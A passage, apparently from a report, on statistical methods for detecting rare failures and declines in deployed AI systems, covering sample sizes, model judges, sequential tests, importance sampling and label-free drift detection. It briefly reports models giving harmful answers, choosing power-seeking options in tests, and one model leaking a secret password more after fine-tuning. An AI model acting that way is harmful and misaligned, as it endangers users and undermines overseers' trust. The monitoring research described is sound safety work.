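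Information is also split between organisations. A developer knows when it changed a model but may not know how customers use it. A deployer, such as the agency with the benefits chatbot, sees users' problems but not the model's training data or internal workings. If wrong answers increase after an update, the agency may receive the complaints while the developer has the information that explains them. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, may have no central organisation to receive reports.

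Participants lacked agreed standards for what to measure, how large a change should trigger a review, and how to respond to such a change. Incident databases use different criteria, so their records are hard to combine. Existing guidance may also focus on the wrong measure. Van Amsterdam and colleagues found that US and European medical regulators' guidance on monitoring mostly concerned predictive performance, which can improve while patients do worse.

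Finally, monitoring costs money and can produce evidence that embarrasses the company paying for it. Workshop participants mentioned pressure to release products quickly, customers who will not pay extra for monitoring, and few rewards for reporting incidents. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* cites Dolin and colleagues' finding that only about 9% of AI healthcare products approved by the US Food and Drug Administration included plans for monitoring after release.

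## How much data does it take to detect a rare failure?

Even an operator with complete records can miss a harmful failure by examining too few cases. The number of cases needed depends mostly on how rare the failure is.

### What a clean test rules out

If a system fails in a share p of cases, the chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

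(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%. For a chatbot with 2 million conversations a day, that would mean 6,000 failures a day. Lowering the bound to 0.01%, or 200 failures a day, takes 30,000 tests without a failure. A single failure in those 30,000 tests would raise the bound to about 0.016%.

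Some failures are far too rare for this approach. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of one prompt in a hundred million that makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts would probably contain none of these, while ten billion prompts in live use would contain about a hundred.

The bound also depends on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies a measured failure rate by the expected number of queries under three definitions of failure. The narrowest counts only harmful replies, and the broadest also counts gibberish and any failure to refuse. Meta's *prevalence metric* gives only an upper limit for very rare violations on Facebook and Instagram, and Meta warns that small movements in that limit may not reflect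 a real change.

### Detecting a change

Finding out whether an update has made a failure more common takes many more cases. If the old rate is p₁ and the new one p₂, each version needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

cases. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the change if it is real, which statisticians call 80% power.

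| Old failure rate | Cases per version to detect a doubling | Cases per version to detect a rise of one-fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,300 | 43,000 |
| 0.1% | 23,500 | 431,000 |
| 0.01% | 235,000 | 4.3 million |

To detect a doubling of the failure rate, the tester needs to see about 24 failures from the old version and 47 from the new one, whatever the original rate. The rarer the failure, the more cases it takes to see that many.

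Suppose the chatbot's operator sends 1% of its traffic, or 20,000 conversations a day, to a new version. The operator can estimate the old version's failure rate almost exactly from the other 99%, so it needs about 158,000 new-version conversations instead of 235,000. Collecting them still takes eight days, even if somebody scores every conversation correctly.

Common errors take fewer cases to detect, but ordinary test sets are small. The standard error of a score is the typical size of its chance variation. For 80% accuracy on 500 questions, it is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or 1.8 percentage points. For the difference between two independent runs, it is about 2.5 points. Two equally good versions would differ by 3 points or more in roughly a quarter of such comparisons, so a real 3-point drop can be mistaken for noise. Noisy evaluations were one reason Anthropic missed its serving bugs in 2025.

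Giving both versions the same questions removes much of the noise, because some questions are hard for both. Suppose the new version gets 20 questions wrong that the old one got right, and 5 right that the old one got wrong. The drop is again 3 points, but its standard error is only √25/500, or 1 point. The exact one-sided McNemar's test gives the chance that a fair coin would land heads at least 20 times in 25 tosses, which is 0.2%. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) recommends this test for models that engineers have modified to run more efficiently, and reports that it can detect accuracy drops as small as 0.3%.

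Pairing helps less when many answers change in both directions. If 75 answers go from right to wrong and 60 go from wrong to right, the drop is still 3 points, but the standard error is 2.3. For rare failures, the benefit depends on whether the same prompts fail every time. If failures occur at random, pairing hardly helps. If the old failures all recur and the update only adds new ones, about 79,000 prompts are enough to detect a doubling of the failure rate from 0.01%, a third of the number in the table.

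A language model picks its answers partly at random, which also adds noise to test results. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, suggests averaging several answers to each question. In one example with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten cuts the smallest difference a tester could reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. Turning off the randomness is a poor substitute, because a question the model gets right 60% of the time becomes one it always gets right, and the test no longer measures what users experience.

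### Failures that come in clusters

These calculations assume independent cases. Miller examined DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, on which a model that misunderstands a passage tends to get several questions wrong. Allowing for this made the standard error three times as large, so the test was about as precise as one with 1,000 unrelated questions. The corrected formula is

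SE = (1/n) · √[Σ_c (Σ_i (s_ic − s̄))²],

where s_ic is the score on question i about passage c and s̄ is the average score. Adding up the deviations within each passage before squaring them means that errors on the same passage reinforce one another.

The rule of three has the same weakness. Suppose a tester sees 1,000 clean replies, all from 20 long conversations. If a fault affects whole conversations, as Anthropic's routing error tended to, the replies amount to only 20 independent tests, and up to 14% of conversations could be faulty. Testing another 20 conversations would help far more than checking another 1,000 replies from the same ones.

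### Judges and false alarms

Few operators can pay people to read 235,000 conversations, so they use model judges. Suppose a judge flags 90% of harmful conversations (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 99% of harmless ones (its specificity). In a million conversations it produces these flags:

| | True rate 0.01% | True rate 0.02% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations flagged | 90 | 180 |
| Harmless conversations flagged | 9,999 | 9,998 |
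| Total flags | 10,089 | 10,178 |
| Flag rate | 1.009% | 1.018% |

Harm has doubled, but the flag rate has barely changed. Detecting that change with 80% power would take about 20 million conversations per version, 85 times as many as with a perfect judge. OpenAI's estimates of how many users show signs of a crisis have the same problem.

An operator who knows the judge's error rates can correct for them:

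true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In the example, this gives (0.010089 + 0.99 − 1) / 0.89 = 0.0001, which is the right answer. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this formula, which dates from 1978, and estimate the judge's error rates from a set of answers that people have also labelled. The correction can change ordinary accuracy scores substantially. If a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones, a model that got everything wrong would score 30% before the correction and zero after it.

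For rare failures, though, a small error in the assumed specificity makes the corrected rate useless. If the operator assumes the judge's specificity is 99% but it is really 98.9%, the corrected rate is 0.12%, twelve times the true rate. If the specificity is really 99.1%, the corrected rate is about −0.1%, which is impossible.

According to Lee and colleagues' variance formula, people would have to label about 5 million harmless conversations just to measure the judge's specificity well enough to estimate the true rate with a standard error of 0.005 percentage points. They could get the same precision without a judge by labelling 40,000 random conversations. Correcting a judge's scores therefore makes sense for common errors, but for rare ones it can require more labelling than it saves.

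The correction also assumes that the judge has the same error rates on every model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this on answers from two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. It scored judges by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than chance. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Using the same error rates to correct both models' results could lead to a confident conclusion that the worse model is better.

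An update could cause the same problem by changing a chatbot's style. If the judge's specificity on the new version's replies were 98.9% instead of 99%, the judge would raise 1,000 more flags per million conversations, while a real doubling of harm would add only 89. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge separately on each model before relying on a comparison.

Having people check the judge's flags is often cheaper. Detecting the doubling then takes about 262,000 conversations per version, of which people need to read only the 2,600 or so that the judge flags. Reviewers discard the false alarms, so the judge's specificity no longer affects the count of confirmed harmful replies. That count could still fall while harm rises if the new version's harmful replies are harder for the judge to recognise.

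### Looking every day

An operator who runs a separate test on each day's data at the 5% level has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days, since 1 − 0.95^30 = 0.79. Rechecking one growing sample raises the risk more slowly, but a false alarm still becomes certain with enough checks.

Sequential tests allow for this. In one simple version, the operator keeps a running score that starts at 1. Suppose the old failure rate is known to be 0.01% and the operator wants to detect a doubling. A failure is twice as likely at the doubled rate, so each one multiplies the score by 2. Each harmless conversation lowers the score by about 0.01%. After n conversations and k failures it is roughly

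2^k · e^(−0.0001n).

If the true rate is still 0.01%, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, so the operator can check it after every conversation and raise the alarm at 20 without exceeding that risk of a false alarm. If the rate has doubled, the alarm comes after about 85,000 conversations on average. A much worse regression triggers it sooner. For example, five failures in the first 4,000 conversations give a score of 21.

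A related tool is the confidence sequence, which *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes as a series of ranges that keep their stated reliability every time the results are checked. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses one to stop sampling a model's answers as soon as the whole range lies above or below the tolerated failure rate.

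For a system that will run for years, a guarantee on the average time before a false alarm may be more useful. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) proposes a monthly check on loan-risk models that runs for at least 20 months on average before a false alarm, provided the paper's statistical model of the loans is correct.

*Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) reports that sequential tests caught bugs and performance regressions in Netflix's canary releases while letting the company monitor each release continuously. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) applies the idea to counts of logged events, where a regression might appear as a rise in errors or a fall in successful sign-ins. Software records those events automatically, but a person or a judge must recognise a behavioural failure before it can be counted, so scoring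 may be the slowest step.

### Checking many subgroups

Testing 20 subgroups at the 5% level gives a 64% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent and nothing is wrong. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the level by the number of tests, which here means testing each subgroup at 0.25%. Each subgroup then needs nearly twice as many cases to keep the same power.

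The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict because it limits only the expected share of flags that are false. For each of the m subgroups, the auditor calculates a p-value, which is the chance of a result at least that bad if nothing were wrong. They sort the p-values from smallest to largest, find the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most 0.05 · k/m, and flag the first k subgroups. Suppose the three smallest of 20 p-values are 0.001, 0.004 and 0.007, and the rest are above 0.05. The limits for the first three are 0.0025, 0.005 and 0.0075, so the procedure flags all three, while Bonferroni's correction flags only the first.

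*Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) shows that the procedure works in large samples for groups that do not overlap, and for overlapping groups when each outcome is a yes or a no. However, the procedure needs reliable p-values, and some methods can fail to produce them for small groups. When *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) divided 1,000 simulated cases among 26 groups, about 38 in each, two of the methods it combined with the procedure falsely flagged far too many groups.

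Statistical corrections cannot make up for having too few cases. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give guidance on comparing subgroups of unequal size, where the size of the smaller group usually limits precision. If an auditor compares 100 questions in Thai with 10,000 in English, and about 10% of answers are wrong, the difference in error rates has a standard error of 3 percentage points, and adding a million more English questions would hardly reduce it.

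*KAISEN* (2026), an auditing method for clinical risk models, marks groups below a minimum size instead of testing them. It also reports the smallest difference each comparison could have detected, so that readers do not mistake a lack of data for evidence of equal treatment.

### Concentrating on risky cases

Operators can save a lot of work by sampling more heavily where failures are most likely, as long as they correct for the uneven sampling. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at Pinterest. It samples more of the risky content, then reweights the results to estimate the share of all views that went to rule-breaking content.

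Suppose a million conversations include 100 harmful ones, and 80 of these are among the 10,000 that a classifier rates as risky. A random sample of 10,000 conversations would contain one harmful conversation on average. If reviewers instead read 5,000 of the risky conversations and 5,000 of the others, both chosen at random, they should find about 40 harmful ones among the risky conversations. Since they read half of the risky group, they double this count to get the group's correct total of about 80.

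The other half of the sample is the weak point because it will usually contain no harmful conversations, and any it does contain will count as 198 each. The estimate is right on average, but finding just one such conversation raises it from about 80 to 278. Even if all 5,000 reviews in this half find nothing harmful, by the rule of three there could still be almost 600 harmful conversations outside the risky group. This kind of sampling therefore works well for tracking known dangers but poorly for ruling out unknown ones.

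The same idea works on a model's replies to a single prompt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) showed why one reply is not enough. They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get around safeguards. When Llama 3.1 8B answered each request once with random sampling turned off, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, at least one answer was harmful for 74% of the requests.

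To avoid drawing so many samples, they made a less safe copy of each model by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity. They then sampled k replies from the copy and estimated the original's failure rate as

(1/k) · Σ h_i · p(x_i)/q(x_i).

Here h_i is 1 if reply x_i is harmful and 0 otherwise, and p and q are the probabilities of that reply under the original and the copy. Suppose the original produces harmful replies 0.01% of the time and the copy 10% of the time, and each harmful reply is 1,000 times as likely under the copy. Then 500 samples from the copy should contain about 50 harmful replies, each with a weight p/q of 0.001, and the estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500 = 0.01%.

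This technique, called importance sampling, matched brute-force estimates with a tenth to a twentieth of the samples. It also worked for flattery and made-up facts in reply to leading but harmless questions, and it helped most where failures were rarest. But it requires access to the model's weights, so outside testers cannot use it on most commercial models. It can also miss kinds of harm that the copy does not produce more often than the original model, and its estimates are affected by errors in the judge used to classify responses as harmful.

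A precise estimate of how often one wording of a request produces a harmful answer may be a poor guide to the rate for another wording. When Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase the requests without trying to defeat the safeguards, the probability of a harmful answer sometimes changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, it rose from about one in eight million to 28%.

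The LessWrong post *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30 fewer rollouts* measures failures in altered versions of a model where they are common, then extrapolates to the original. According to the post, the pattern this relies on is empirical and may not hold elsewhere.

### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

A developer may also want to know how bad the worst case will be among far more queries than it can test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate this by extrapolating from the riskiest queries in a small test, even if none of them has produced a failure.

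To forecast rare failures, researchers can first estimate the probability p that each query in a sample leads to the unwanted behaviour. They convert this to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. They then plot each of the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that these points often lie close to a straight line, which can be extended to estimate the scores of rarer queries.

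For example, suppose one query in 100 has at least a 0.06% chance of causing a failure, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1.1% chance. The scores are −2.0 and −1.5, so each tenfold increase in the number of queries raises the score by 0.5. The line then predicts a 6.6% chance for the worst query in 10,000 and 19% for the worst in 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions for making dangerous substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by far more than a factor of ten.

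They also tested whether ordinary system prompts, such as one for a health assistant, would lead a model to choose power-seeking or similar answers to multiple-choice questions. The forecast probability was off by 5 percentage points on average. When no test prompt had yet made the bad answer the more likely choice, which is when a forecast matters most, it was off by 14 points.

Most of the tests on dangerous substances measured the probability of one fixed sentence or keyword, because estimating the probability of any harmful answer took too much computation. Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to remove this limitation, and their forecasts closely matched the results on unseen queries. But they used 30% of their queries to predict results for the other 70%, which is much easier than forecasting for 100 times as many queries.

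Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecasts on real user prompts labelled as toxic in a dataset, and measured the chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all 11 models, typically by factors of 5 to 246. The test was harsh because they made each forecast from only 44 prompts and reported each model's result at the deployment size with the largest error. With 5,000 prompts and other measures, such as the length or toxicity of replies, the forecasts were more often too high.

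They trace the errors to three sources. Chance variation in the top scores tends to make forecasts too high. The true relationship may be curved, which can cause errors in either direction. The most dangerous source is a rare kind of prompt that appears in live use but not in the test. In one of their experiments, optimised attacks made up 0.32% of prompts, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. If common prompts carry little information about the rare kind, no method of extrapolation can predict the result.

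One solution is to fine-tune the model so that the forecast becomes more accurate. This cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings and by a factor of 3.2 on the toxic prompts. The training needs a safeguard, because a model can become more predictable by becoming worse. Without one, the forecast improved in a game where the model had to keep a password secret, but the highest probability of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%. The training also needs scores for as many cases as the developer wants to forecast, so it saves data only if the trained model can be reused for many later forecasts.

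## Can a decline be detected without knowing the right answers?

Labels often arrive late or never, so researchers have looked for signs of decline in the system's inputs and outputs, which an operator always has. These signs are useful only if they are related to errors, and unlabelled data cannot show whether that relationship still holds.

### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose a benefits agency uses a classifier to decide who is eligible, and it gets 2% of applications wrong. It correctly refuses another 10% because the applicants' savings are slightly over the limit. The government then raises the limit so that this 10% become eligible. If the same people send in the same applications, the classifier will make the same decisions as it would have under the old limit, but 12% of them will be wrong instead of 2%.

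A monitor without fresh labels has only the applications, the decisions and the old labelled cases to work with. These are the same in both worlds, so

P(alarm if the limit rises) = P(alarm if it does not).

If the agency keeps the chance of a false alarm in the first world to 5%, its chance of detecting the failure in the second world is also at most 5%. Neither a million more applications nor a better algorithm would raise that limit.

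In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove more generally that even someone who knows everything about the old data and the new inputs can't work out an arbitrary classifier's new accuracy without a further assumption that determines the right answers for those inputs. They also show that no single method works for every kind of shift, because the same observations can fit several kinds.

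For example, suppose a clinic's classifier diagnoses flu in everyone with a fever. In the old data, 90% of patients with flu and 30% of the others had a fever. This month the share of patients with a fever has dropped from 60% to 36%. Flu may have become rarer but still cause fever as often as before, or fever may have become rarer but still be as strong a sign of flu.

| | Old data | Now, if flu became rarer | Now, if fever became rarer |
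|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a fever | 60% | 36% | 36% |
| Patients with flu | 50% | 10% | 35% |
| Classifier's error rate | 20% | 28% | 17% |

The classifier has become either worse or better, and the count of fevers fits both. Every method therefore has to assume something:

| Method | Sign of trouble | What has to hold for the sign to track errors |
|---|---|---|
| Input test | New inputs look different | Errors rise when inputs change, and only then |
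| Confidence | More low-confidence outputs | Low confidence goes with errors as it did before |
| Disagreement | Similar models give different answers | Right answers are unchanged, and models disagree where the main one fails |
| Error predictor | A second model expects more errors | The second model recognises the new errors and raises no more false flags than before |
| Fresh labels | More outputs are wrong | The labelled cases are representative and the labels are right |

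### Testing whether the inputs have changed

A two-sample test asks whether two sets of cases could plausibly have come from the same source. One common version, maximum mean discrepancy, turns each case into a list of numbers and measures how similar the cases are to one another:

gap = average similarity within the old set + average similarity within the new set − 2 × average similarity between the sets.

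If the sets come from the same source, the gap should be close to zero. To judge its size, the tester pools the cases, splits them at random many times and recalculates the gap each time. If only 1% of random splits produce a gap as large as the original one, chance is a poor explanation.

In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) tested ways to detect changes without knowing the right answers, using 239,235 chest X-rays taken at a Canadian hospital system between 2016 and 2020. They checked for changes in the images, in the outputs of a classifier for 14 findings such as pneumonia, and in both together. The combined test detected the arrival of COVID-19 in spring 2020 and the end of the first wave, though with a delay, while the classifier's AUC hardly changed.

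They conclude that a stable score does not show that the patients are the same. But an operator checking whether the classifier had got worse would have received an alarm when no decline had been measured. The AUC may also have missed a decline, because it covered the 14 findings and not COVID-19 itself, and its labels came from software that read radiologists' reports, which the pandemic could also have affected.

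The test's sensitivity varied in ways the researchers could not explain. With 4,000 images in each set, the test detected a change when 5% of the new set was replaced with images of patients aged 18 to 35, but it took 30% for patients aged 65 and over. With 500 images in each set, it did not detect even a large increase in the share of men, and a small hospital might need months to collect 4,000 X-rays.

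How different an input looks is also a poor guide to harm. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) trained a network on clean images of handwritten digits, then tested it on images that were blurred, had a zigzag drawn across them, or had the digit moved to one side. To a person, moving the digit seems the mildest change, but it was the only one that consistently raised the error rate by more than their limit of 10 points. A test for changes in the inputs would flag all three with enough data.

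### Counting low-confidence answers

Garg and colleagues propose a simple way to estimate accuracy from confidence, meaning the probability a classifier assigns to its chosen answer. Their method, average thresholded confidence, has three steps:

1. Measure the error rate on old labelled cases that the classifier did not train on.
2. Find the threshold at which the share of old cases with lower confidence equals that error rate.
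3. Estimate the new error rate as the share of new cases below the same threshold.

Suppose a classifier gets 100 of 1,000 old cases wrong, and exactly 100 have a confidence below 0.62. If 180 of the next 1,000 cases fall below 0.62, the estimated error rate is 18%. This estimate is correct if the classifier gets 180 of the new cases wrong, even if they aren't the same 180 that fall below the threshold. The method can also work when the classifier is generally overconfident, because the threshold is chosen to match the number of errors on the old cases.

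The method fails when the classifier becomes more overconfident. Suppose 200 of 1,000 new cases are of an unfamiliar kind, and the classifier gets 100 of them wrong but has low confidence in only 10. The other 800 are like the old cases, with 80 errors and 80 low-confidence answers. The method counts the 90 low-confidence answers and estimates an error rate of 9%, but the real rate is 18%. Since the old rate was 10%, the operator sees a slight improvement when the error rate has nearly doubled.

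The experiments are consistent with this. When Garg and colleagues tested a version based on how widely a classifier spreads its probabilities, its estimates for newly collected versions of ImageNet, a large photo collection, were off by an average of 0.8 percentage points, compared with 6 for a simple average of the confidence scores. When the new images showed kinds of object absent from training, such as new varieties within a familiar category of animal, the thresholded estimate was off by an average of 7 to 18 points, depending on the dataset. It was still more accurate than the alternatives, but an operator could not rely on it to detect a five-point decline.

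*Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) shows how little average confidence can move. It followed a model trained on Telegram data from January, without retraining it:

| Month | Average lack of confidence | True error rate |
|---|---|---|
| January | 21.2% | 13.4% |
| February | 23.2% | 24.0% |
| March | 24.7% | 27.5% |
| April | 24.2% | 30.9% |
| May | 24.2% | 34.6% |

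The signal rose at first, so a sensitive alarm might have gone off in February. After March it fell slightly and then stayed flat while the error rate rose by another seven points. A model trained on Reddit data from 2019 showed a similar mismatch. By 2023, its error rate had risen from 15.3% to 34.5%, while the signal had risen from 24.1% to 26.8%.

### Asking whether similar models disagree

Because of underspecification, models that fit the same training data equally well can give different answers on new cases. If the models disagree more than usual, that is a warning sign that the training data did not determine the answers.

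Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, turn this idea into a test called D3M. It works in three stages:

1. Train. The developer trains a classifier whose last layer learns a range of plausible outputs for each case instead of a single one. Drawing from that range produces many slightly different versions of the classifier.
2. Calibrate. The developer takes a batch of familiar cases, without labels, and draws 5,000 versions. For each version, the developer counts how often its answers differ from the main classifier's, and keeps the highest count. Repeating this for 1,000 batches shows how high the count normally gets.
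3. Deploy. The operator does the same with a batch of new cases and raises an alarm if the highest count is above, say, the 90th percentile of the familiar batches.

For example, the highest count in a batch of 50 familiar cases might be 12 or lower nine times out of ten. A new batch with a highest count of 17 would trigger the alarm. Setting the threshold at the 90th percentile gives a false alarm rate of about 10% per batch when nothing has changed. The operator no longer needs the training data, which helps if it contains medical records.

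Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three public datasets in which a classifier was known to do worse on the new cases. One has heart patients from different hospitals, one has a newly collected set of everyday images called CIFAR-10.1, and one has slides of lymph node tissue from a hospital not used in training. The table gives the share of harmful changes that each method detected:

| Method | Cases in batch | Heart patients | Everyday images | Tissue slides |
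|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input test: can a classifier tell old cases from new? | 50 | 98% | 4% | 59% |
| Uncertainty of several separately trained networks | 50 | 64% | 68% | 82% |
| Detectron, an earlier disagreement test | 50 | 82% | 83% | 96% |
| D3M | 50 | 69% | 74% | 99% |
| D3M | 10 | 38% | 40% | 89% |
| D3M | 200 | 99% | 99% | 100% |

The input test did best on the heart patient data and was useless on the everyday images, which look almost the same as the old ones but are harder to classify. D3M performed more consistently across the datasets, though its results on small batches varied a lot between training runs. Detectron often did better with small batches, but it needs the training data and has to train more models after release.

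These detection rates are probably optimistic. The researchers chose D3M's settings partly by how well it detected the same kind of change, which an operator could not do without knowing in advance what change to expect. They also repeated training until they had ten runs with a false alarm rate below 10% on familiar cases, and left out the others. An operator could do the same before release.

They also used records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals to predict death within 14 days. A model trained on records from before 2018 stayed about as accurate in later years, and D3M, set to a 5% false alarm rate, rarely raised an alarm. They also trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52, then added patients over 85. Accuracy fell, and D3M detected the change about as well as the other methods. This was an extreme test because the older group was more than nine times as likely to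 die.

D3M's formal guarantees are weaker than they first appear. They cover an idealised version, for yes-or-no questions, that searches through every model of a given type that does well on the old data. Its false alarm rate is at most

α + (1 − α) · O(e^(d − nε²)),

where α is the chosen rate, n is the number of training cases, ε is a small safety margin on the error rate, and d measures how flexible the type of model is. For a simple model with plenty of data, the second term is negligible. For a network with millions of weights, d can be far larger than nε², and the formula then gives no useful limit. The guarantee also applies only to changes that don't increase disagreement, which is not the same as changes that don't increase errors.

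The detection guarantee holds only if the greatest possible disagreement is higher on the new cases than on the old ones. Otherwise, the chance of detection is hardly higher than the false alarm rate, however many cases the operator collects.

The proof that links disagreement to errors assumes that the right answers have not changed, so D3M is still subject to the two-worlds problem. The proof also depends on a condition that no real shift meets. It requires disagreement to rise by at least 2(κ + ε), where ε is now the model's error rate on old data and κ is the largest change in any group's share of the inputs. The inputs on which two models disagree are one such group, so disagreement can never rise by more than κ. The evidence that D3M detects errors is therefore experimental.

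The link can fail because, when two models disagree on a yes-or-no question, the wrong one may not be the one in use. And if every version is confidently wrong in the same way, there is no disagreement to detect.

### Checking after every case

D3M tests one batch at a time, so the risk of a false alarm grows with every batch. Podkopaev and Ramdas avoid this problem with a confidence sequence, which allows constant checking. Their method needs labels, though these can arrive late.

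The operator first uses old labelled cases to calculate U, an upper bound on the old error rate. After each new labelled case, the operator calculates L, a lower bound on the average error rate since release. The alarm goes off when

L > U + tolerance.

The tolerance is the increase the operator will accept, so a harmless shift should not trigger the alarm. If each of the two bounds holds with 97.5% probability, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, even if the system runs for years.

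One simple formula for L is

L = r − 0.85 · √[(ln ln(2t) + 0.72 · ln(5.2/δ)) / t],

where r is the observed error rate after t cases and δ is the permitted chance that the bound ever fails. Suppose U is 12.5%, the tolerance is 5 points and δ is 2.5%. If the new error rate is 25%, L passes 17.5% after about 750 labelled cases. At 1,000 cases this bound lies 6.5 points below the observed rate, compared with 2.7 for an ordinary one, and the difference is the price of being able to look at any time. Podkopaev and Ramdas use more complicated bounds that take account of how much the errors vary, which usually gives an earlier alarm.

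An average over all cases since release also reacts slowly to a late failure. If a system has an error rate of 10% for 10,000 cases and 25% after that, the average takes another 10,000 cases to reach 17.5%. One remedy is to start a new test at every case and raise the alarm when any of these tests detects a decline. The guarantee then changes from a limit on the probability of ever raising a false alarm to a minimum average time before one.

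Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, replace the new labels with a second model that predicts the first one's errors. Such predictions tend to be poor, so they use them only to flag cases that are likely to have large errors. They set the threshold on old labelled data so that fewer than 20% of flags are wrong. Then they track

share of new cases with large errors ≥ share flagged now − share wrongly flagged in the old data.

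Suppose the second model correctly flagged 8% of the old cases and wrongly flagged another 2%. If it now flags 19%, and wrong flags still make up no more than 2% of all cases, then at least 17% of cases have large errors. In practice the operator also subtracts a margin for chance. The assumption about wrong flags protects against false alarms but not against missed failures. For example, a change in the savings limit can cause errors without changing which applications the second model flags.

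In experiments with artificial shifts, this method detected 83% of the harmful ones, and 11% of its alarms were false. Using the predicted errors directly detected 67%, and 41% of the alarms were false. But the researchers made the main models weak on certain groups by removing those groups only from the training data, so the second model could still learn from labelled examples of them. The results are therefore good evidence that the method can detect growth in a known weak spot, but they are less informative about new weak spots.

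A test on US census data was harder. The researchers trained a model for each state on 2014 data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then applied it to other states and later years. The method caught 48% of the harmful shifts with few false alarms (1.9%). Using predicted errors directly caught only 1%. Some of the missed shifts may have been trivial, because any increase in error counted as harmful.

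### Betting against "nothing has changed"

A conformal martingale is a running score like the one in the sequential test for rare failures, but the operator does not need to know the old failure rate. For each new labelled case, the operator calculates the prediction's error and finds the share p of old cases with a larger error. An unusually large error gives a small p. If nothing has changed, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

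The operator bets on large misses by multiplying the score by 1.5 − p after each case. If nothing has changed, this factor averages exactly 1, so the score has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100 and raising a false alarm. If misses become larger and p is 0.1 every time, the score grows by 40% per case and passes 100 after 14 cases.

Ordinary versions raise an alarm at any change, including harmless ones. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, address this by giving more weight to old cases that resemble the current inputs. If a hospital begins to see more young patients, WATCH compares their predictions mainly with those for earlier young patients. A second martingale looks only at the inputs, and the combination helps to identify the cause:

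| Main martingale | Input martingale | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet | Alarm | Inputs have changed, but the method can adjust |
| Alarm | Alarm | Inputs have changed too much to adjust |
| Alarm | Quiet | The right answers have changed |

The last row is the savings-limit case, which WATCH can detect because its main martingale uses labels. Without labels, the operator would have only the input martingale, which would not raise an alarm.

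On three datasets where the right answers changed, WATCH raised the alarm after an average of 116 to 190 cases, compared with 537 to 803 for Podkopaev and Ramdas's method. Ordinary martingales were just as fast, so WATCH's weighting avoids needless alarms but does not speed up detection. When the researchers instead allowed an average of one false alarm per 20,000 cases, Podkopaev and Ramdas's method was nearly as fast as WATCH on two of the three datasets.

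The paper's main theorem requires that a new case not depend on the order of earlier cases, though it may depend on which cases they were. Early versions of the paper omitted this condition. Prinster and colleagues later added it and gave a counterexample to the original theorem. WATCH's main setting meets the condition, so the experimental results stand.

### When the answer is free text

These methods can be applied to text inputs with little difficulty. For example, Garg and colleagues' method estimated the accuracy of an Amazon review classifier to within 1.6 percentage points on average. Models that generate text are harder to assess because most of these methods assume a fixed list of possible answers.

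Input tests are the easiest to apply to text, because software can turn a user's question into a list of numbers, as it does with an X-ray. They can show that people are asking about new subjects, but not whether the replies are good. Kore and colleagues caution that their results cover only chest X-rays and need testing on text.

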